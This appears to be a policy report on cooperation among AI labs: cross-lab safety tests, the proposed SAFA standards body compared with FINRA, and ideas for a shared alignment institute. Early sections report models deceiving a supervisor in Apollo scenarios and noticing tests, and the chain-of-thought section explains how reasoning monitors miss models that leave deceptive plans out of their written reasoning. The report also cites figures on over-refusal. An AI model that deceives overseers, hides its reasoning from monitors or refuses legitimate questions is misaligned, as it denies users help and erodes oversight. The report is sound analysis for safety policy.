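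On one of OpenAI's two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they answered. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. A cautious one that declines 70 of 100 questions gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a bolder one that declines 10 gives 45 of each. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A doctor looking up a dose might prefer the cautious model, while someone compiling a pub quiz might prefer the bolder one.

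To test for deception, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, on 13 scenarios and ran each one 100 times per model. In one scenario, an agent could gain access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then faced a situation where using it would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which may have affected their behaviour.

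### What the labs learned and changed

Neither company described a serious flaw that it first discovered through its rival's tests. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. The most novel tests, in its view, covered unusual topics, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing on its own initiative or drifts into spiritual language in long conversations. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its own tests, but it gave few specifics.

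The refusal results best show what a rival's tests can add. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 refused needlessly in under 1% of conversations, while OpenAI found that Claude models declined most of the questions in some tests. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic counted harmless requests that a model refused as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI counted factual questions that a model declined to avoid giving a wrong answer. Either kind of refusal might annoy a customer, but a company that ran only one of the tests would be misled about how often its model refuses.

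Both companies had released newer models by the time they published their results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and reported improvements on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy with Claude Opus 4.1. It had also changed the standing instructions in its products to reduce sycophancy. Much of this work was probably under way before the tests, since the changes came so soon afterward, and neither company attributed a particular change to the other's results. There is no evidence that either lab delayed a product because of the exercise.

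The companies also disagreed somewhat about what to do next. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing tools to make future rounds easier, and thought independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes could help provide them. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and work better when the testers know the models well. It thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. This is probably true, but a developer can train a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or not, so a rival's unpublished tests are still useful.

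### A shared position on reading a model's reasoning

Researchers at rival labs can also cooperate without access to one another's models, by taking a shared position in public. In July 2025 researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's summary, they argued that this monitoring is an effective but fragile way to understand possible scheming.

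In OpenAI's tests of deception, when o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this in its reasoning. Opus 4 was harder to read because it often avoided words associated with deception while doing something deceptive. A monitor looking for stated plans to deceive would catch o3 but might miss Opus 4. Monitoring could also stop working if a developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, since the model might learn to leave such reasoning out and misbehave anyway.

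The paper needed no budget, board or contract, so it was an easy way for researchers at competing companies to take a common position. But it doesn't bind their employers. A lab whose researchers signed it could still release a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The Forum later published a brief on the subject, but no joint body has the power to object to such a release.

Hidden reasoning also limited the 2025 exercise. OpenAI quoted from Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic could not run any test that depended on private reasoning text. It therefore couldn't monitor the chain of thought of o3, whose reasoning OpenAI found easier to interpret.

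### Plans for more testing between the two labs

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the exercise, but they reportedly discussed a more formal version in 2026. The Information reported the talks that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, citing one person familiar with them, according to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through their APIs. The proposed agreement excluded unreleased models and required each company to promise not to keep the other's data. Neither company commented, and The Information could not establish whether they had finalised a deal.

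Later accounts conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating a deal to test each other's models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting. There is no sign that they have signed an agreement since.

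The reported terms would have given the testers the same basic access as in 2025, but a contract could have made that access more secure. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, after the joint tests but before the results came out. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by having programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. A binding agreement could let safety testing continue through a commercial dispute like this one. The promise not to keep data would address Ehsan's related worry that a tester could distill the model it is testing.

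### Musk's proposal for testing before release

The 2025 exercise and the reported deal covered only released models, but a warning is most useful while a company can still hold a model back. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, proposed in July 2026 that competitors get a week or two of early access to each new model and that leading labs hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the government would step in only if a company had flagged a security problem that the developer was failing to address. The proposal would go well beyond the Frontier Model Forum, whose members do not share unreleased models with one another.

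Musk repeated the idea in September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies as participants, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He admitted that the arrangement might be imperfect but thought it would make finding problems far more likely. He said his competitors had not agreed to it. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought the American and Chinese governments were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal at their summit that month. American labs were also working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, so they would probably be reluctant to hand over new ones early.

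A week or two is short compared with the 2025 tests, which ran through June and into July. Automated testing would help, since one of Anthropic's automated testers took about half an hour per investigation. But people still have to check whether an alarming conversation comes from a real fault in the model or from a badly designed test, and this is harder with an unfamiliar model.

Rival labs also have mixed motives when they judge each other's models. A lab could exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's launch, or keep quiet about one in the hope that the rival will do the same for its own model. Musk wants the government to act when a lab ignores a warning, but he also argues that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. These cases are likely to be the hardest to judge, because the companies themselves disagree.

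The proposal might still change what labs do, because ignoring a rival's warning could be expensive. Ehsan reports that Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after such a warning. Ehsan argues that this liability is also why voluntary testing may not last, since a lab that stays out avoids the risk of a written warning being used against it in court. In his view, a rule that applied to every lab would remove the advantage of staying out.

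By autumn 2026 the labs were instead giving access to outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and Apollo will have access to some unreleased models. This is much deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

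Labs also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters report in The Indian Express. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time, which would make it harder for them to compare companies. People familiar with the talks also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to its systems. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Like the AI Safety Fund's grantees, evaluators that want more work have more reason than a rival lab to avoid offending the labs they test.

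## Would a standards authority set up by the labs bind them?

The Frontier Model Forum cannot punish a member that ignores its advice, and a lab that tests a rival's model cannot stop the rival from releasing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might go further, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write standards for companies that build the most advanced models. The standards would bind a lab only if it faced consequences for breaking them, and in late September 2026 Stan reported that the body's enforcement powers were still unclear.

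### How a federal plan became an industry plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026 that the United States create a standards body to test the most capable models. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would provide most of the money. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier class. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

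Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The 30 days is a maximum, so a lab could submit its model a week before launch and still comply with the proposal.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

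Demis Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog to open within months and have a board with an independent majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By then he had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials.

The labs had a commercial reason to want predictable rules. In June, Anthropic disabled its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to an export-control order, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. A body with published tests and a fixed review period would be easier to plan around, even for a lab that did not care about safety.

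On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the version carried by Claims Journal. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

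According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the other two labs had asked for more government involvement than Hassabis had. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases as soon as it was set up. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and could use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

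SAFA, as the three companies planned it in September, would have less power than any of these proposals. The White House's draft order for a regulator did not win enough support inside the administration, so the companies went ahead with a body that the government would not oversee.

SAFA does not seem to have opened by December 2026. At least one news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but neither company announcements nor major news coverage seems to confirm it. OpenAI's statements in November also suggest that no common standards were in use. The company told NPR that there were no standards yet for outside assessors working inside a lab, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still urging developers to create shared safety norms, according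 to the Kyrgyz outlet 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*. These statements are only modest evidence that SAFA hadn't launched, because it could have been set up without having written any standards yet.

### What SAFA would do

李 reports four planned functions, and none of them is deciding whether a company may release a model.

SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that labs grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A common standard could specify how early testers receive a model and whether they may test it without its safety filters. A lab could then no longer claim outside testing after giving testers only two days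 with a restricted version.

SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. This would fill a gap, since the Frontier Model Forum's private channel has no category for accidents. A rule might require a lab to report within a few days whenever its agents enter another organisation's systems without permission. It's unclear whether reports would go to SAFA's members, the government or the public. A lab will probably be less candid if its report might reach a prosecutor, but a report that only rivals see does little for the people the accident harmed.

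A standards authority could also turn the labs' voluntary commitments into specific practices. OpenAI's new assessor programme shows why this might be useful. In September, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. When OpenAI announced the details in November, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four assessor organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

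OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether the company has kept its promise, because "employee-like" is too vague. SAFA could define the term by listing the systems that assessors may see and the staff they may question. But OpenAI would help write that list, and the three labs could comply most easily by making their current practices the standard.

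A written standard might still make promises harder to abandon. In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its executives agree to, but to rewrite a shared one it would have to persuade its rivals, who might be willing to weaken it too.

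Finally, SAFA would decide which auditors are qualified to check the labs. This might keep out firms that know little about AI and approve whatever a client shows them. But it would also give a body run by the labs a say over who may audit them. An auditor that had embarrassed one of the founders, for example, would need SAFA to renew its certificate.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources for increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add more tests. The two bodies could duplicate each other's work. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported in July that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. The administration had already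 replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Some tests would be hard for SAFA to run without the government. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are correct, and many of those are secret. Hassabis wanted the body to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on such questions. The results could also be sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, while a body with early access to every lab's models would quickly produce some and become a prime target for spies.

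The choice of leaders was also open in September. The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser came from both political parties and from industry:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist
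- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI

Barnes and Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. Both know the subject well, but the pool of experts is small. Barnes's organisation, METR, is one of the four that OpenAI has hired as assessors, so she could end up advising the body that certifies it. Accounts differ on how far recruitment had gone. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reported that the companies had not yet formally contacted some people on the list.

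### How FINRA binds brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit funded by its members, as SAFA would be, but its power comes from law. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business, because the firm can no longer lawfully deal with the public. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

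| Power or safeguard | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary, with the terms undecided |
| Inspection | FINRA's own staff examine firms | Support for outside testers and certified auditors, with in-house testing undecided |
| Fines | Yes | No power announced |
| Expulsion | Usually puts a firm out of business | An expelled lab could go on selling its models |
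| Government oversight | The SEC | None planned |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not settled |

The other powers have force because the law makes membership compulsory. A broker pays a FINRA fine because it could eventually lose the right to trade if it refused. If SAFA expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could still release its next model right away. It would lose some public trust, and perhaps some customers, but it would stay in business.

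Congress would probably have to act before SAFA could have FINRA's powers. The SEC is an obvious supervisor because, as Kahn explains, it already has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But that authority covers the securities business, and releasing a language model isn't a securities transaction.

The payoff comparison by Askell and colleagues shows what a penalty could achieve. In the earlier example, once the prize for rushing alone rose to 4, a lab would rush however much it trusted its rival. Now suppose that any lab that rushes pays a penalty F. With the other payoffs unchanged, and p still the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is rational when

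5p − 2 > 4p − F, or p > 2 − F.

With a penalty of 1.5, a lab will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. With a penalty above 2, it will be careful whatever the rival does. If SAFA catches only half of the labs that rush, the fine has to be twice as large to keep the expected penalty, F, the same. Good auditing and large fines can therefore partly substitute for each other, but neither works without the other.

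The founders could create a penalty without Congress by signing a contract that allows SAFA to fine them. A court could enforce it. The contract would need a long notice period for leaving, or a lab could resign just before a release that broke the rules. It would also need careful drafting, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. There is no report that the companies have discussed such a contract.

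Banks, insurers or government departments could make losing a certificate expensive by refusing to use models that had failed a SAFA audit. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier designation would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". Prestige might persuade a company to join, but it seems a weak reason to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

Even FINRA, with all its powers, has many critics. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who said the fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labeled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may see more misconduct than a neutral observer would,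 and a regulator might reasonably move slowly with a new power. Still, Bennett's complaint applies with more force to AI, because a company that earns $1 billion a month from a new model would rather pay a $50 million fine than wait 30 days for a review.

Two other agreements overlap with SAFA, but Google has signed only the first. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. The Paris call of November also has no clear means of enforcement. According to BetaKit, it commits Anthropic, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere to common technical standards and to shutting down systems that go wrong.

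SAFA might help both agreements by writing standards that an auditor could check. But companies such as Cohere and Mistral would then be following rules that three larger American competitors had written.

### Barriers to smaller companies

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made a related objection on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the three labs' plan. The Straits Times reported that he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere has since signed the Paris call alongside two of the companies he criticised, which suggests he was sincere.

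Rules can favour large companies even if the people who write them don't intend it. The big labs already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, as Axios notes, while start-ups and open-source developers would have to build these from scratch. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a lab with $20 billion in revenue and 20% at a start-up with $50 million.

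Hassabis answers that models below the frontier would be exempt, so a typical start-up would pay nothing. Any company could join by building a good enough model, and he wanted open-source representatives on the board. This answers much of the objection, but the exemption ends abruptly. A start-up whose model scores just below the threshold would take on every duty with its next version, just as it began to compete with SAFA's founders. The founders would also influence the threshold. They could set it low to burden smaller rivals, or word it so that one of their own cheaper models escaped testing.

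SAFA could charge small companies less and pay for their tests out of the large labs' fees. Giving small companies easier tests would be harder to justify, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company built it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about barriers that the government creates. He generally opposes anything like a licence for AI models. In July, according to Claims Journal, he suggested that pressure for government approval was one way the United States was "tying itself in knots" while Chinese developers caught up. Yet he thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Hassabis's version could eventually have become a condition of selling in the United States. Without that prospect, an industry-only SAFA should worry Sacks less, but it is also less able to bind anyone.

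### Control by the industry

Other critics think that a body funded by the labs will be too gentle with them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made this case in September in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressing the need to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest. In an earlier Brookings article, he and Blair Levin had called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply to everyone, because otherwise companies that cut corners would leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. SAFA might supply uniform standards, at least among its members, but it has no evident way to enforce them.

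Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, was harsher about the July proposal. According to Kahn, he called it self-serving and thought it suited an industry intent on racing ahead regardless of the harm. This charge of legitimacy cover is a little unfair to Hassabis, who had asked for federal oversight and a system that could become mandatory. It fits the September plan better, because that plan has neither.

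The standard defence of industry bodies is that the industry has the expertise. Nguyen and colleagues agree that people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies. That supports letting the labs help design tests, and perhaps run some, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide what counts as a pass. An article in Lawfare argues for self-regulatory organisations under federal supervision, a model that financial regulators have used for nearly a century. SAFA would also be self-regulatory, but without federal supervision.

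An independent board would help bind the labs. FINRA's rules give public members a majority, but the Council on Foreign Relations piece warns of "composition drift", in which those members' interests change until the board no longer puts the public first. A former official who joins the board and then begins advising AI companies would still count as a public member unless the rules said otherwise.

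They also propose a more thorough remedy, separating three kinds of work and funding each differently. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The labs would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already runs common AI benchmarks. Evaluating models would be separate from both. Their proposal compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated.

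SAFA's plan combines roles that this remedy would separate. One body, which three labs are setting up, would write the standards, decide which models they cover and approve the auditors, and it might also run the tests. The founders could object that nobody else will pay. That is a fair point about testing, which needs a lot of computing power, but writing specifications mostly takes people and meetings. A foundation or a government could probably afford to fund the writing, and the labs would still pay for testing.

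Even a fully independent SAFA would have trouble deciding what to measure. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. A lab's model might pass in March, and the lab might then give it new tools in April that let it do things nobody tested. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter, which would keep them current but make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

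Pachocki's November proposal would avoid some of this by limiting development instead of certifying products. He wants developers to agree not to pass a limit, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, and lower values usually mean a more capable model. Labs would have to calculate perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their figures to be comparable. SAFA would be well suited to writing that method down. Enforcing the limit would be much harder, because a lab could pass it during training without anyone outside knowing.

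Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but he wants a clear roadmap to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow. SAFA's founders could meet part of Bengio's demand by publishing a date by which they will ask Congress to make the standards compulsory. This would also make it harder to present SAFA as a substitute for law.

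### Meta and open-weight developers

Meta and many of the companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can then download to run it) are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations. Nobody has settled the membership rules, and 李 reports that SAFA's standards could still apply to these developers if their models become capable enough. But SAFA could not force an unwilling company to take part, and Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination.

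SAFA would begin without many of the companies that make open-weight models. Testing before release matters most for these models, because a developer can switch off a closed model if SAFA's auditors find a dangerous flaw in it but cannot recall an open-weight one. Hassabis told Axios in July that dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities could reach open-source models within 18 months, though he also expected risks from the major labs' own future models.

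Under Hassabis's original plan, once passing the tests became compulsory, the rule would cover every frontier model sold in the United States, open or closed, American or foreign. Kahn points out that foreign regulators might then rely on the American results, as many do with the Food and Drug Administration's decisions on medicines. The rule still wouldn't cover a model that a government built for its own military.

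Starting with three willing labs may still be worthwhile, since they build many of the most capable models and could work out the tests before a law required them. How long they would keep to the standards depends partly on how far ahead they are. A 30-day review would use up most of a six-week lead but only about a sixth of a six-month one. In July, Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the gap stays that small, each review would take up more of the members' lead, while rivals outside SAFA could release whenever they liked.

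## What would a shared alignment institute be?

A shared alignment institute would do some of the research, for every lab, on how to make models do what people intend. SAFA could require labs to show that their models behave that way, but somebody would still have to work out how to achieve it. The main proposals for such an institute come from individual researchers, and no frontier lab appears to have adopted one.

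### Proposals for an institute

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives the fullest description of a shared alignment institute, which it calls an "AI Safety Project". The paper compares the project with a scientific commission, a standards organisation and a body for spreading access to AI. Ho and colleagues modelled it on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, a fusion reactor that several governments are building together.

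The Project would have a lot of computing power and many engineers, and would recruit leading experts, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. They would study how to evaluate models, train them to be reliable, and monitor them after release. Ho and colleagues expected governments worried about the risks, such as those of the United States and Britain, to lead the Project along with labs and civil society groups. They wanted broader membership later, so that developers around the world would accept its findings.

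*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes a similar case for a CERN-style project, but warns that leading labs might do less safety research of their own. Suppose five labs each spend 100 a year on alignment. If each gives 20 to an institute and cuts its in-house spending by 30, the total falls from 500 to 450. The institute would have to prevent enough duplicated work to make up for the loss.

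CERN may also be a misleading model. Physicists go there because it has accelerators that no university could afford, whereas in AI the labs already own the best models. A new institute would have to start by borrowing models from the companies it was supposed to help. ITER is a discouraging example because it is nine years behind schedule and private fusion start-ups are on track to overtake it (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An alignment institute that moved so slowly would be studying models that the labs had replaced years before.

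In an interview on 9 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for international research institutes devoted to making AI benevolent (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, he urged governments, universities and companies to form a consortium of safety institutes. He argued that countries may refuse to share what makes their AI smarter but should be willing to share what makes it benevolent, because no country wants to lose control of AI (Pandaily, *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*).

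Each country would do its own research and give the results to everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Nobody would need to lend anyone a model, but the results would be harder to check. If Chinese researchers reported a training method that stopped their model from deceiving people, American researchers could try it only on their own models. If it failed, they might not know whether the method was bad or the models were just different.

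| | AI Safety Project | CERN-style project | Hinton's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members jointly, with no budget set | Not specified, though the aim is to share costs | Apparently each country for itself |
| Who does the research | Recruited experts, some perhaps with a second post at a lab | Researchers including some from leading labs | Each country's own institutes |
| Access to models | By agreement with the labs | Not specified, but with limits on membership and strict security | Not specified, though no country would need another's models |
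| Publication | Safety findings public; inventions with commercial value owned jointly or licensed cheaply to members | Open but secure sharing between leading nations | Alignment methods shared with everyone, capability methods kept private |

Hinton's network has no known funder. The Good Ventures foundation gave US$700,000 for him to continue his own safety work at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026), but that money does not pay for an institute.

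The labs' statements have come closer to this idea than their plans have. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough", but it proposed shared standards as the remedy, including standards for when to slow or stop development. Hassabis wanted his standards body to have excellent technical staff and plenty of computing power for large-scale testing, The Straits Times reported. A body with those resources could later take on research, though nobody has announced such a plan for SAFA.

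### The Alignment Project

The closest existing equivalent is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its initial backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and public funders. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when new contributions brought the total to £27 million, about three times the size of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not give the other companies' shares. Google and Meta are not among the funders.

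More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from the Institute's alignment researchers.

The Institute described three of the projects in detail:

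- LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes when its designers choose what it remembers and forgets.
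- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might be able to predict what kind of model a training run will produce and steer it towards a safer one.

The Institute has not announced any findings from the grants, which is unsurprising so soon after it awarded them. The fund's future is more worrying, because the Institute promised in February to open a second round that summer, but by August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. It still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

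A grant programme's managers can't redirect researchers after awarding the money, as an institute's managers can. Applicants choose their own problems, and the funder chooses among the applications. If a team in Stanford finds a promising method, the Institute, as a funder, can tell the other 59 teams about it but can't order them to drop their work and help. The director of a laboratory could move 20 people to the new method within a week.

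That freedom also has advantages. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so 60 teams with different ideas may do better than one laboratory with a single plan. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions.

The programme also largely avoids the question of access. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research that people could pursue outside frontier labs. According to Business Today (2026), it also considered frontier developers uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing. This division of work is sensible if the labs do their share, but it means the grants mostly do not support research that requires a lab's secrets, for which a shared institute would be most useful.

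The UK AI Security Institute is closer than its fund to what Ho and colleagues had in mind. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that government institutes do their own research as well as funding other people's. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models.

But it belongs to one government, and its access to models depends on the labs and the labs' own government. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving it early access to their models for safety testing, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A shared institute outside the United States could face the same problem even if every lab wanted to cooperate.

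### How labs could give an institute access

Some alignment research needs only an old or small model. Other research needs a very capable one, because a weak model may be unable to deceive its overseers in the way researchers want to study. The amount of access an institute needs also depends on the question it is studying, such as whether a model hides its real reasoning.

1. Researchers could start by sending the model thousands of prompts and looking for answers that don't match its stated reasoning. An ordinary customer's access would be enough.
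2. To find out what happens inside the model when it hides something, they would have to record its internal activity. This usually requires the weights, or a lab willing to run the experiment for them.
3. To remove the tendency, they would have to train the model further and check that it had not simply learned to hide its reasoning better. If the tendency came from the original training, they might also need to know how the lab had trained the model.

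A lab could support the later steps by lending its weights, by letting researchers run experiments on its own computers, or by sending staff.

Lending the weights gives researchers the most freedom. They can study the model's internals, alter it and repeat one another's experiments without asking permission. But the weights are the product, and a lab can't take back a stolen copy. Researchers could also learn the model's architecture, which may help a rival build something similar. If six labs lent their models to one institute, a single break-in could expose all six, so the institute would need better security than any of its members.

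A lab that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can record what researchers do and cut them off if they misuse the model, though someone might still distill it. This arrangement gives the lab power over the institute, because the lab could see which weaknesses the researchers were looking for and end their access just before an embarrassing result. It might also end access for an innocent reason, such as a shortage of computing power before a launch.

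A lab can send staff without handing over a model. A researcher from Google could tell the institute which of its ideas had already failed at Google, which might save months of work. But the researcher would also learn what the people from Anthropic and OpenAI knew, and would still know it after returning to Google. Labs already worry about outside evaluators carrying secrets to competitors, and an employee of a competitor is a more obvious risk.

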